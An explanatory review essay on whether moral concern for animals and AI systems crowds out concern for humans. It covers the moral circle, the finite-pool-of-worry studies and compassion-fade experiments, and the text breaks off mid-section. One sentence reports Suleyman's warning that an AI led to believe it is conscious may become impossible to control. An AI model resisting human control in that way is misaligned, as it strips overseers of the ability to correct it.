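# Does moral concern for nonhumans reduce concern for humans?

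## The claim that care for nonhumans is taken from people

Moral concern is the degree to which a person thinks a being's interests should count when deciding what to do. A driver who brakes for a squirrel, but would not swerve into oncoming traffic for it, has some moral concern for squirrels and more for the people in the other cars. Some people campaign for animals to get more moral concern, and a few now ask whether AI systems should get any. Both groups often hear the objection that this concern would be taken from humans.

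The social psychologist Adam Waytz recalls in *No, You Can't Feel Sorry for Everyone* (Nautilus, 2016) that after Cecil the Lion was killed in Zimbabwe, commentators complained that the public was mourning one lion while overlooking countless human murder victims. Whether they were right is partly a psychological question, which researchers can study without deciding how much a lion ought to count.

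Psychologists call the set of beings a person cares about morally the moral circle, and picture it as rings around the self. *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) lists the rings from the inside outward: family, friends, local community, nation, all humans, all mammals, all animals, all living things, and everything, including inanimate matter. Someone who drives her mother to the clinic, gives to a flood appeal abroad and carries spiders out to the garden has a circle that reaches past the human rings. The idea goes back to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, who in 1869 described benevolence as spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and then the animal world. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In Lecky's account, concern for each new ring adds to concern for the rings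 inside it. People who claim that care for nonhumans is taken from humans reject this, and hold that concern for the outer rings grows by reducing concern for the inner ones.

Within the human rings, the ingroup is the people someone counts as their own, and the outgroup is everyone else. For a Duke basketball fan on the night of a game, other Duke fans are the ingroup and North Carolina fans are the outgroup. The distinction matters here because concern for nonhumans might not reduce concern for all people equally. A man who grows fonder of animals could care just as much for his children but less for strangers abroad. People also rank the rings differently. Some ascribe greater moral worth to human outgroups than to animals and ecosystems, and others do the reverse (Kirkland et al., 2022).

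A situation is zero-sum when whatever one party gains, another must lose, as when two children divide the last slice of cake. Spillover is an increase or decrease in concern for one group caused by a change in concern for another. For example, a man who takes in a rescue dog may start to look out for the elderly neighbors he meets on walks. He may also become so absorbed in the dog that he stops caring how his brother is getting on.

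### Two statements about AI

The claim is strongest when it rests on limited resources rather than on advocates disliking people. A person has only so much attention, sympathy, money and time, and people in need already get too little of each. Much of what goes to a hen or a chatbot would otherwise have gone to a human. An advocate for nonhumans therefore leaves some people worse off, however much she cares about them.

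Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, made an early version of this argument about machines. (By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and explicitly not owned people.) Her premise is that human time and attention are too precious to waste on "something of no consequence." She adds that "humans have only a finite amount of time and attention for forming social relationships." People increasingly satisfy the drive to socialize with radio, television and computer games, each of which resembles real company more closely than the last. A robot companion that people mistake for a peer would be an even closer substitute.

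Bryson proposes to assess an individual's loss in three steps: how much time and other resources the person gives a companion, what the person gives up as a result, and whether the benefits outweigh the losses to that person and anyone else the neglected activity would have affected. For society, the loss is "time, money and possibly other finite resources being given to a robot" that would otherwise have gone to people.

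She offers little evidence that such a transfer happens. She cites the political scientist Robert Putnam on the decline of "social capital" in the twentieth century and suggests that faux-social entertainment is a likely explanation, but she does not test this. She also concedes that isolated elderly people are healthier with companion animals, especially dogs, so bonding with a robot could in some cases be a net benefit. If a dog keeps a lonely widower well enough to see his friends, the time he spends with the dog does not reduce his time with them.

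Bryson also argues that extending the title "human" to a machine serves to "further devalue real humanity." Her worry is that the status of being human would mean less, and someone could hold it even if time and money were unlimited.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, makes the current version of this claim in his essay *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (August 19, 2025). He describes AI that shows every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. He worries most that many people will believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights, AI citizenship and "model welfare," which means giving weight to interests that AI systems may have. Most of the harms he lists are delusion, dependence and political division, but two bear on whether moral concern is scarce. He says model welfare would "complicate existing struggles for rights" and end up "distorting pressing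 moral priorities." He urges readers instead to "focus all our energy" on people, animals and nature.

Suleyman's phrase "all our energy" implies that concern is a fixed budget, but a fixed budget gives him no reason to protect animals and exclude AI. If concern is limited, a hen competes with a child for it just as a chatbot does. His essay treats animals and AI differently because he thinks there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in today's AI. Limited concern only makes a mistake about AI consciousness more harmful.

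He has kept to this ranking. In a later post on X, he wrote that welfare concerns "should be focused on humans," and again included animals and nature, according to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). By then he was relying on a different argument, one about safety that research on compassion cannot settle. CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* reported that in a September 2026 essay he criticized the AI company Anthropic for teaching its model Claude that it may be conscious, and warned that a system with that belief may be impossible to control.

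The psychologist Lucius Caviola gives the most exact version of the scarcity argument in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025). He treats the harm as an opportunity cost, because time, energy and money spent on AI systems that feel nothing could have gone to beings that do feel, "such as humans or animals." He also describes the opposite error. If some AI systems can suffer and society dismisses the possibility, the victims could number in the billions. Which error to fear more depends on whether the systems are sentient, but an hour spent caring for them can't be spent on people in either case.

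### Attention, feeling, and money and time

Bryson's phrase "time and attention" combines things that can be separated. The claim has at least three versions, depending on which resource is supposed to run out.

One version concerns attention: what people notice, read about and keep in mind. An evening with a documentary on factory farms is an evening without one on care homes. (Its best-known relative, the finite pool of worry, is the hypothesis that more worry about one threat means less about others.)

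Another version of the claim concerns feeling. In his Nautilus essay, Waytz writes that "Empathy is a zero-sum game," and he gives two reasons. The first is that love of the ingroup and hatred of the outgroup share a neurobiological basis and reinforce each other, so a person who lost all the hatred might lose some of the love. The second is that compassion takes mental work. People have to regulate their own emotions, reflect on themselves, attend to someone else and recognize that person's suffering, and these abilities tire. He compares them to working memory, where a person holding a nine-digit policy number in mind will find it harder to recall the insurance agent's phone number.

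Neither argument shows that compassion is "zero-sum." The argument about love and hate concerns loyalty and hostility between groups of people, and it is unclear what it implies about lions. The argument about tiredness does support a limit, but a limit produces a trade-off only in someone who has reached it. Waytz compares the limits of compassion to those of an athlete's body, but an athlete spends most of the day well below her limit and can take on a small task without giving up another. He also reports that the limit can change. Practicing meditation made people more likely to offer a chair to someone on crutches, and people who came to believe that empathy can grow showed more of it toward those of another race or ideology.

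The version about money and time starts from the fact that both are limited, which requires no psychological assumptions. A dollar given to a donkey sanctuary cannot also go to a hospice, but most other uses of that dollar are not gifts to people in need either. If the donor would have spent it on a film, the hospice has lost nothing. Likewise, a robot companion that replaces an evening of television takes no time away from other people. Showing that resources are finite is therefore not enough, and the argument depends mostly on the second step in Bryson's accounting, which is what the person gives up.

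Any one of these versions can be true of a person while the other two are false:

- **Attention only.** A woman follows a trial about cruelty on a pig farm for a month and misses the news that the local homeless shelter is in trouble. When a neighbor tells her, she is as upset as she would ever have been, and she sends her usual check.
- **Feeling only.** A veterinary nurse comes home from a day of putting animals down with little sympathy left for her brother's divorce. She still thinks about it, hears him out for an hour and lends him the rent.
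- **Money only.** A retired teacher with a fixed sum for charity moves half of it from a children's hospital to a bird reserve. He thinks of the sick children as often as before and feels for them as keenly, and the hospital is short all the same.

A study that measures only one of these therefore doesn't settle questions about the others. Answers to a question about moral concern may not be closely related to any of them. Caviola makes a similar point about AI systems, that believing they are sentient could change how people interact with them but have little effect on how people vote.

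### Competition, independence and mutual support

Concern for nonhumans and concern for people can be related in three ways. They compete if more of one leads to less of the other, are independent if one can change without affecting the other, and support each other if more of one leads to more of the other.

Concern for nonhumans and concern for humans could support each other or be independent. Graham and colleagues describe two opposed tendencies in every person, one that draws concern inward, with sources including family attachment, loyalty, threat and scarcity, and one that extends it outward through compassion, a sense of fairness, and a dislike of drawing a line between those who count and those who do not. A person who comes to care about pigs because she dislikes drawing such lines has the same reason to care about foreigners. Legislators in Maine once assumed something like this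 when they passed a statute telling teachers to impress on children "the great principles of humanity as illustrated by kindness to birds and animals." The two concerns are independent when the reasons for them are unrelated, as they may be for a man who loves both whales and his grandchildren.

Favoring humans and helping strangers both appear very early. In one experiment that Graham and colleagues review, ten-month-old infants preferred characters who comforted humans and shoved objects to characters who did the opposite. Other studies found one-year-olds helping strangers with no benefit to themselves. These tendencies will conflict when a person has to choose between them, but that does not mean they draw on a fixed total of concern. Wide concern also does not have to come after concern for those nearby. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues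 (2025) report that in several domains younger children start with a wider moral circle than older ones, contrary to the common belief that children care for their family first and for distant others later.

Researchers have four main ways to tell the three relations apart. A survey correlation measures how closely two attitudes are associated across many people questioned once. In a panel, researchers question the same people repeatedly. In a randomized experiment, they assign people at random to receive or not receive a treatment, such as an article about animal suffering. Donation records show what people gave and to whom.

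| Relation | Survey correlation | Panel of the same people | Randomized experiment | Donation records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those who care more about nonhumans care less about people | When someone's concern for nonhumans rises, their concern for people falls | Raising concern for nonhumans lowers concern for people | When a donor gives more to animals, gifts to people fall |
| Independence | No link | No matching change | No effect on concern for people | Gifts to people stay the same |
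| Mutual support | Those who care more about nonhumans also care more about people | Both rise together | Raising concern for nonhumans raises concern for people | Gifts to people rise too |

Survey correlations are the easiest of these to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because they compare different people, while the claim is about what happens within one person. Household spending shows the difference. Households that spend the most on holidays also tend to spend the most on restaurants, because they have more money. But when a household on a fixed salary takes an expensive holiday, it has less left to spend on restaurants. Concern could work the same way. Some people may be warmer than others toward both animals and strangers, yet each of them might still have to care less about one to care more about the other.

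Comparisons between people can also suggest a trade-off where none exists. Suppose that people who like animals tend to become vets and people who like company tend to become nurses. A survey of the two professions would find that those who care most about animals care least about people, even if caring about animals had never reduced any vet's concern for people. The same caution applies to political differences. Liberals draw wider moral circles than conservatives on average, but Graham and colleagues distinguish such differences between people from conflicts within each person. The average difference does not show how a particular liberal's care for her family changes when she starts to worry about fish.

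A panel study comes closer to an answer because it compares each person with herself at another time, but something else may have changed in between. A pay rise could increase her giving to both animals and people, and a bereavement could lower her interest in both, without either concern affecting the other. Random assignment deals with this problem because chance spreads such events across the groups, but a half-hour experiment may miss a loss of concern for people that builds up over years. Donation records can cover those years and involve real money, but they don't include donors' reasons. A donor who drops a children's charity in the year she finds an animal charity may have replaced one with the other, or may have already become unhappy with the children's charity.

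## Panel studies of worry and attention when a new threat appears

In early 2020, most people in the world began to worry about COVID-19. Some researchers had recently surveyed large groups about climate change, so they could survey the same people again to see whether that worry had shrunk. They were not studying compassion for animals or machines. But if people have a fixed amount of worry, the pandemic should have left less of it for everything else, and worry about a hen or a chatbot would draw on the same amount.

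### From limited emotional resources to a pool of worry

The idea of a finite pool of worry grew out of research on how people prefer to time emotional events. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer found that people generally prefer to spread these events out. For example, someone who expects a rejection letter and a large repair bill would rather open them in different weeks. They explained that coping with an event uses up a limited emotional resource, which then renews itself.

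If the resource refills within days, two worries compete only when they arrive close together, and over a year a person could worry fully about both a drought and a war. The effects of bad events also don't always add up. *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events* (Seta, Haire and Seta, 2023) reports experiments in which people felt worse about one highly negative event than about two negative events together. If each event used up its own share of the resource, the second should have made them feel worse.

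In 1997, the psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea of a limited resource to competing threats to explain why environmental concern rises and falls. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she wrote that when worry about one risk increases, concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry." She cited Linville and Fischer for this, but a preference for spacing out bad news does not show that one fear reduces another.

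In her proposed mechanism, people judge danger in two ways. One is fast and automatic, and produces a feeling such as dread. The other is slow and relies on rules and statistics. When the two disagree, people usually act on the feeling, so they take precautions against what frightens them rather than what is statistically dangerous. Worry therefore prompts people to act. If they can worry about only a few dangers at once, a near and vivid danger will displace worry about a distant one.

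Weber's main evidence came from an experiment that she and two colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers planned a season's crops twice, the second time with a forecast of unfavorable weather. Each time, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. When they had the forecast, their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed.

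Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. Those correlations compare different farmers, who may have different problems, such as tax trouble or a dry field. The fall in political worry is better evidence because it happened within the same people. But Weber describes no comparison group that planned twice without a forecast, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same questions again. Farmers might also have lowered their rating of one worry just to show that another now mattered more.

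Weber also describes another way worry can fade, which she calls the single action bias. People who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, even when several steps would be wise. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming typically changed how they grew their crops, changed how they priced them, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Taking the first step seems to relieve the worry. If a woman with a new interest in animals stops worrying about the homeless after a single donation to help them, the new interest might appear to have crowded out her concern, even though the donation relieved it.

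The rival hypothesis, affect generalization, is older. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of someone's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. A sad story raised the estimates for all causes, even those unrelated to the story. On this view worry spreads like a mood, so a man shaken by a burglary next door also worries more about fire. Affect generalization therefore predicts that the pandemic would increase worry about climate change, while the finite pool hypothesis predicts a decrease.

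### Climate concern after the 2008 crash

Before COVID-19, the best-known evidence for a finite pool of worry was the fall in climate concern after the 2008 financial crisis. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber attributed that fall to the economic collapse, and an earlier one in 2001 to the September 11 attacks. "We only have so much attention and worry to go around," she said. Lorraine Whitmarsh in Britain, and Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal in the United States, also linked the recession to declining concern. The hypothesis fits the order of events well, and the risk of losing a job is a more immediate problem than sea levels decades from now.

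The form of the decline fits less well with the idea that people have a limited supply of worry. Whitmarsh found that people expressed the decline as doubt about whether climate change was real or severe, but someone who has run out of worry should still believe that the climate is changing. The doubt suggests that people changed their minds about the facts, perhaps because expensive climate policies are harder to accept in a recession.

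Politics could also have changed people's minds. Weber (2010), in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*, argued that worldview and political ideology guide which threats people attend to. In the United States, the parties were moving apart on climate during those years. In late 2009, hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, which skeptics presented as proof of misconduct. Many polls also sample different people each time, so they can't show whether the same people became more worried about money and less worried about climate.

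People may also deliberately decide that one problem can wait. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) calls this rational prioritization and distinguishes it from a limit on worry. For example, a patient with chest pains who cancels a dental appointment can still care about his teeth, but his survey answers could look the same as those of someone who no longer can.

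### The same people before and during the pandemic

COVID-19 provided a cleaner test because it arrived suddenly, on a known date, and for reasons unrelated to climate politics. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) first surveyed 2,777 people in April 2019, with quotas to match the UK population. Of these, 1,858 responded again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Both times, they answered four questions about how serious climate change was and five about how strongly they believed it was real and caused by humans.

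Three of the four seriousness ratings did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious climate change was for "you and your family," fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. That is a Cohen's d of 0.09, or about a tenth of the typical spread in people's answers. But people became slightly more convinced that climate change was real on four of the five belief questions, with effects between 0.05 and 0.08.

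In the middle of a lockdown, Evensen and colleagues also asked respondents whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the United Kingdom, Europe and the world. For the United Kingdom, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent chose climate change. Climate change led by 45 percent to 40 for Europe and by 55 to 33 for the world.

This is weaker evidence against a finite pool of worry than it looks, because the questions were about beliefs, and a person can believe climate change is very serious without worrying about it. Evensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later studies measure feelings more directly. They also consider whether climate news in the meantime, such as the school strikes and the Australian wildfires, had raised concern just enough to hide a loss. They doubt it, because the views of people who had heard about these events changed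 no differently from those of people who had not, and only 3 percent reported that they or a relative had joined the strikes.

They also suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession. If familiar concerns are hard to dislodge, competition between concerns would be more likely to reduce concern for AI systems, which is new, than concern for family and neighbors, which is about as familiar as a concern can be.

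The Norwegian panel measured worry itself. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) analyzed 7,998 people who answered "How worried are you about climate change?" in both January 2020 and January 2021. Their worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Among everyone who answered in at least one of the two years, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39, less than a tenth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary.

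Gregersen and colleagues then checked whether the virus was responsible. If worry about infection had reduced worry about climate, the people most afraid of infection should have lost the most climate worry. But in a subsample of 2,065 people who answered questions about both, the correlation between worrying that a family member would catch the virus and the change in climate worry was 0.03, or practically zero. People who worried more about infection also tended to worry slightly more about climate change.

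The differences by age support the same conclusion. Climate worry fell among Norwegians born before 1980 but not significantly among younger ones, who were about as worried about the virus as most older groups. Something other than fear of infection must therefore explain why older Norwegians became less worried about climate.

The new worry in the Norwegian test may have been too small to displace much, because few respondents were very worried about catching the virus and Norway had relatively few cases and deaths. By January 2021, people may also have grown numb to the virus. The panel tested fear of infection, but a restaurant owner, for example, might have feared bankruptcy far more. Money worries could still have displaced some climate worry, as they may have done after 2008.

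The two panels' results are closer than reviewers have tended to suggest. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) lists the Norwegian study as support for the hypothesis and the British one as a challenge to it, but neither panel showed a change as large as a tenth of a standard deviation. A fall that small is compatible with a finite pool only if the pool is very large or the pandemic took very little from it. Only one of the panels tested the proposed cause, and its results did not fit that explanation.

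*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) compared nationally representative surveys from 28 countries across Europe. Climate concern rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, and slightly between 2020 and 2021, with the largest increases in countries where it had been low. In models that allowed for differences between countries, greater fear of COVID-19 was associated with greater concern about climate change. This supports affect generalization, but the association could also arise because some people are generally anxious, even if none of their fears caused another.

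What people fear about a threat may also matter. In an online survey of 434 US adults in February 2021, those who thought COVID-19 was a severe disease were more concerned about climate change, while those who thought they were likely to catch it were less concerned. One reading is that people who see the world as dangerous worry more about other threats, while people who feel personally in danger worry less about them. A nurse on a COVID ward might then be less concerned about climate change than a retired man who follows the death toll from home.

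That distinction would matter if it held up, but a single survey can't establish it. American Democrats took both threats more seriously than Republicans did, which could explain the link with severity but less easily the link with susceptibility. In Norway, though, people who worried more about being infected themselves were also slightly more worried about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if personal danger crowded out other worries.

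### Attention fell where worry did not

The British study had already found signs that "attention and worry," which Weber's remark treats as one supply, can change separately. Evensen and colleagues analyzed about 124 million tweets sent from UK locations. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of tweets from March 2019 to February 2020 and in 0.064 percent from March to August 2020, when 1.511 percent contained "covid."

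Hardly any of the fall in the share for "climate" occurred simply because shares of tweets must add up to 100 percent. If "covid" tweets had displaced all other topics equally, the share for "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.143 percent. Perhaps people have a limited appetite for grim public news, so one such topic displaces another more than it displaces jokes or recipes. Or perhaps there was less to tweet about, since lockdown ended the mass climate marches of the year before.

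In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China, using self-reports, Twitter and news coverage. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about it did not. They confirmed the result in a large American sample followed over time. They concluded that there was limited evidence for the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which Weber, a coauthor, had proposed.

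An early poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Of the survey responses, 15,000 came from repeated surveys between December 2019 and August 2020. When COVID-19 cases rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about both increased. The most useful comparison, within individuals, showed that when a person's worry about COVID-19 went up, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. A permanently anxious temperament can't explain that, because it would affect the person's answers in every survey.

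Some other event could still have raised both worries, or people might have seen the threats as connected. Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues found in *Credible Threat* (2020) that people do regard a pandemic and climate change as similar kinds of risk. Sisco and colleagues found that this perceived similarity accounted for only part of the link. Worry about terrorism also rose, which suggests a general increase in unease, since terrorism has little in common with a virus.

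Even attention did not fall for every topic other than COVID-19. On Twitter and in the news, attention to the economy and unemployment also rose, because lockdowns closed businesses. A new threat seems to reduce attention to unrelated threats and increase attention to threats it makes worse. If so, news about bird flu on a poultry farm could lead readers to think more about the workers there, while a court case over a captive elephant would give them no similar reason to think about people.

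Less attention to a threat can do harm even when people worry about it as much as before. Bostrom and colleagues also ran an experiment in which American internet users tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on. In a survey experiment that Błaszczyk and Dyczek review, Europeans gave less support to climate policy after a mention of COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after a message about climate alone. But another experiment, in Germany, found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action. Support in a survey may depend partly on what people are thinking about at that moment, which is easier to change than what they care about.

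Some studies that researchers cite as evidence for a finite pool of worry measure attention rather than worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, for example, found that discussion of climate change on Twitter declined as COVID-19 cases rose. But people tweet about what is new, and someone whose mother is ill may stop posting about the climate without worrying about it any less.

### Predators and prey among public concerns

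A pandemic is a single event and tests the effect in only one direction. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Sotis, 2023) examines ordinary changes in public concern in 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. Sotis used data from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion surveys, on concern about the environment, the economy, safety, social issues and immigration. She fitted a Lotka-Volterra model to the data, which biologists use for populations that eat, compete with or help one another.

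Let *E* be the level of concern about the environment and *M* the level of concern about the economy. In its standard form for two populations, the model is:

*dE/dt* = *E* (*r* − *sE* + *aM*)

*dM/dt* = *M* (*q* − *tM* + *bE*)

The left side of each equation is how fast a concern is growing. The terms *r* and *q* are the rates at which each concern would grow if it were rare and alone, and *s* and *t* slow that growth as the concern becomes common. The interaction terms are *a*, the effect of economic concern on the growth of environmental concern, and *b*, the reverse effect. Suppose environmental concern is growing by 5 percent a year, and each extra percentage point of economic concern lowers that rate by 0.2 points. A recession that raises economic concern by 10 points would cut the growth to 3 percent.

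The signs of *a* and *b* give the relation between the two concerns:

| Effect of economic concern on environmental concern (*a*) | Effect of environmental concern on economic concern (*b*) | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Each pushes the other down, as the finite pool of worry predicts |
| Positive | Positive | Each raises the other, as affect generalization predicts |
| Negative | Positive | Economic concern is the predator and environmental concern the prey |
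| Zero | Zero | The two are independent |

Sotis often found the predator-and-prey pattern, with concern about the economy as the predator and concern about the environment as the prey. More economic concern tended to reduce environmental concern, while more environmental concern tended to increase economic concern. Other concerns also often reduced environmental concern. Sotis suggests a "pyramid of worries," in which basic worries such as the economy feed on the rest, and the environment is generally the prey.

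The phrase "finite pool" implies that more concern for either side means less for the other, so it leaves out one-way effects of this kind. If concerns for people and for nonhumans were related in the same way as concerns for the economy and the environment, a crisis among people could reduce concern for animals, while a campaign for animals would not reduce concern for people. This is only a possibility, because Sotis did not measure concern for animals.

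Such data call for caution, partly because the survey question can itself create competition between concerns. A long-running Eurobarometer question lets people name at most two important issues facing their country, so someone who newly names inflation may have to drop the environment, however much she still cares about it. The period from 2012 to 2019 was also unusual, because much of Europe recovered from a debt crisis and, near the end, the school strikes put climate change in the news. Economic concern could fall while environmental concern rose without either affecting the other.

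### Climate worry in wartime Ukraine

One objection to the COVID-19 studies is that the threat may have been too mild for many participants. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of stress and sleep in young people, suggests that pressing daily worries may reduce climate anxiety, especially among those in great hardship. War should be a harder test than the pandemic was in Norway during a winter with few infections.

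Błaszczyk and Dyczek analyzed telephone interviews with 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine. The interviews took place in September and October 2023, about twenty months into the full-scale Russian invasion. Respondents rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "my life changed completely," and slightly more than half chose 10. They also rated how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

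Those who chose 10 were more worried about climate change than the least affected group, who rated the war's effect at 5 or below. About 56 percent of them were highly worried, compared with about 44 percent of the least affected group. After adjusting for age, sex and place of residence, their odds of high rather than low climate worry were 2.35 times as great. Among those who chose 6 to 9, about 40 percent were highly worried, and their adjusted odds did not differ significantly from those of the least affected group.

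Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that beyond some threshold, a catastrophe destroys people's sense that the world is safe and makes other disasters easier to imagine. A family that has watched a power station burn, for example, may find it easier to picture a failed harvest. A more mundane explanation is that some people tend to choose the most extreme answer on a scale. If they do so when asked both how badly their lives have been damaged and how much they fear the weather, their answers would produce an effect that appears only at the top of the scale.

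The interviews also took place at one time, so they can't show whether anyone's worry changed. People in eastern Ukraine, closest to much of the fighting, were less likely to be highly worried about climate change than people in the west, center or south. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest historical, cultural and economic reasons for this, but a finite pool of worry would also produce this difference.

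### From worry about threats to concern for beings

Worry about a threat differs from moral concern for a being. A shepherd can worry about wolves without thinking their interests should count. The Ukrainian question was about bad weather that respondents might suffer themselves, and a person who fears a heatwave may fear only for herself. Worry about climate change can include concern for polar bears and for strangers in Bangladesh, but none of these studies separated those concerns from fear for oneself.

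Fear may also spread more easily than sympathy. An alarmed animal benefits from watching for every danger, so one fright could make a person more alert to others. This does not imply that pity for a caged hen makes people kinder to refugees. Affect generalization in worry therefore counts against the idea that worrying more about one thing must mean worrying less about another, but it gives little support to the idea that concern for animals increases concern for people.

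The pandemic is still informative because of its size. It closed schools, killed relatives and filled the news for months, and no campaign for animals or AI systems has affected people nearly as much. If worry about the pandemic barely reduced worry about climate change, a documentary about pig farming is unlikely to leave a viewer unable to worry about people. This argument has a gap, because a pandemic raises people's general level of alarm, which could hide a loss of concern for other problems. Sympathy for pigs does not raise alarm in this way, so any loss of concern it caused would not be hidden.

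Researchers can't randomly assign people to live through a pandemic, so these studies can't rule out that other events in 2020 affected their results. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about different dangers, as they have done with narratives about AI risk, but a few minutes of reading is a much weaker test of whether worry is limited than a year of lockdown.

The attention results apply here more directly, because reading about pigs leaves less time for reading about people. They suggest that someone absorbed in a campaign for animals may miss news about people, as the woman who followed the pig-farm trial missed the trouble at the homeless shelter. How much the shelter loses depends on whether someone tells her, and on whether newspapers and legislatures, which can also address only so many issues, still address homelessness.

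## Laboratory experiments on the limits of compassion and empathy

Sympathy for victims may run out even if worry about threats does not. Experimenters test this by showing people an appeal for one victim or for several, then comparing how much sympathy they feel and how much they give. In some experiments, people gave less to several victims than to one. Someone who thinks concern for nonhumans reduces concern for humans could cite these results as evidence that compassion runs out almost immediately.

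Compassion fade is the decline in feeling or helping per victim, and sometimes in total, as the number of victims rises. If a man gives $10 to help one child and $12 to help four, his total gift rises, but the amount per child falls from $10 to $3. If he gives $8 to help four, the total also falls, which is stranger because four hungry children need more food than one.

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular victim than to unidentified or statistical ones. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to it in 1968. The American public donated over $700,000 for "Baby Jessica," a child who fell into a well in Texas. The victim can also be an animal, as when donors gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog adrift on a ship near Hawaii. An appeal for one named child usually differs from an appeal for millions in both the number of victims and the detail given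 about them, so the effects of number and detail are easy to confuse.

### Rokia and the statistics

Identifying a victim usually means describing her, so donors may be responding to the description. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by identifying victims without describing them. In a field experiment, they asked for donations to build a house for a needy family. Some people read that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected," but nobody learned which family it was. People gave more when the charity had already chosen.

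In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills each for completing a survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who received the letter about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who received the statistics gave $1.17.

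Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about this tendency. On average, they gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to statistical victims. The lesson made giving more consistent by reducing gifts to Rokia, while gifts to statistical victims were about the same as without it.

In another of the experiments, 159 people read about Rokia, the statistics, or both. On average, they gave $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistical victims, and $1.43 for Rokia when the statistics appeared beside her. Reminding people of others in need reduced donations to Rokia by about a dollar, and none of that money went to the others.

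Small and colleagues argue that a single victim arouses sympathy and that calculation weakens it. They tested this with another 165 people, some of whom did arithmetic while others reported the feelings that words such as "baby" aroused. People who did arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much as people who reported their feelings, while gifts to statistical victims hardly differed. The evidence about sympathy itself is weaker, because in the experiment with the lesson, people who read about Rokia gave more than people who read statistics but did not report significantly stronger feelings.

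### From one child to eight

Donors may prefer Rokia to three million strangers more because they see her photograph than because she is one child. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues therefore gave every child a name and a photograph and varied only the number of children. They first asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 crowns they would give to Rokia, to a boy named Moussa, or to both. The students offered an average of 37.7 crowns for one child but 26.3 for the two together.

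The difference was much smaller when another 168 students donated real money. They gave 24.5 crowns for one child and 21.5 for two. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It is not significant on the usual two-tailed test, so it could easily be due to chance.

Västfjäll and colleagues then showed 107 students appeals for one, two and eight children, and carried out one randomly chosen donation decision for each student. The average gift was 24.9 crowns for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, or less than 3 crowns per child in the group of eight. Sensors on the students' faces also recorded less activity in the muscle used for smiling when there was more than one child, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker positive feeling.

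In an experiment with 131 students and hypothetical gifts, offers fell from 31.8 crowns for one child to 20.0 for eight unrelated children. When the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family, students offered 32.1 crowns. Each group had only about 26 students, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But the drop is hard to explain as exhausted compassion, because calling the eight children a family should not have restored it.

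### Storks, polar bears and pandas

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same effects with animal victims in three experiments with American students. In each experiment, the researchers also asked the students whether they considered themselves environmentalists.

In one experiment, 181 students read about a plan to build 450 breeding platforms for wood storks that had lost theirs in a hurricane. Some read that the population was 1,100 storks and others that it was 25,000. Non-environmentalists said they would consider giving $14.46 on average when the population was small and $9.49 when it was large. Among environmentalists, the averages were $18.08 and $19.00 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

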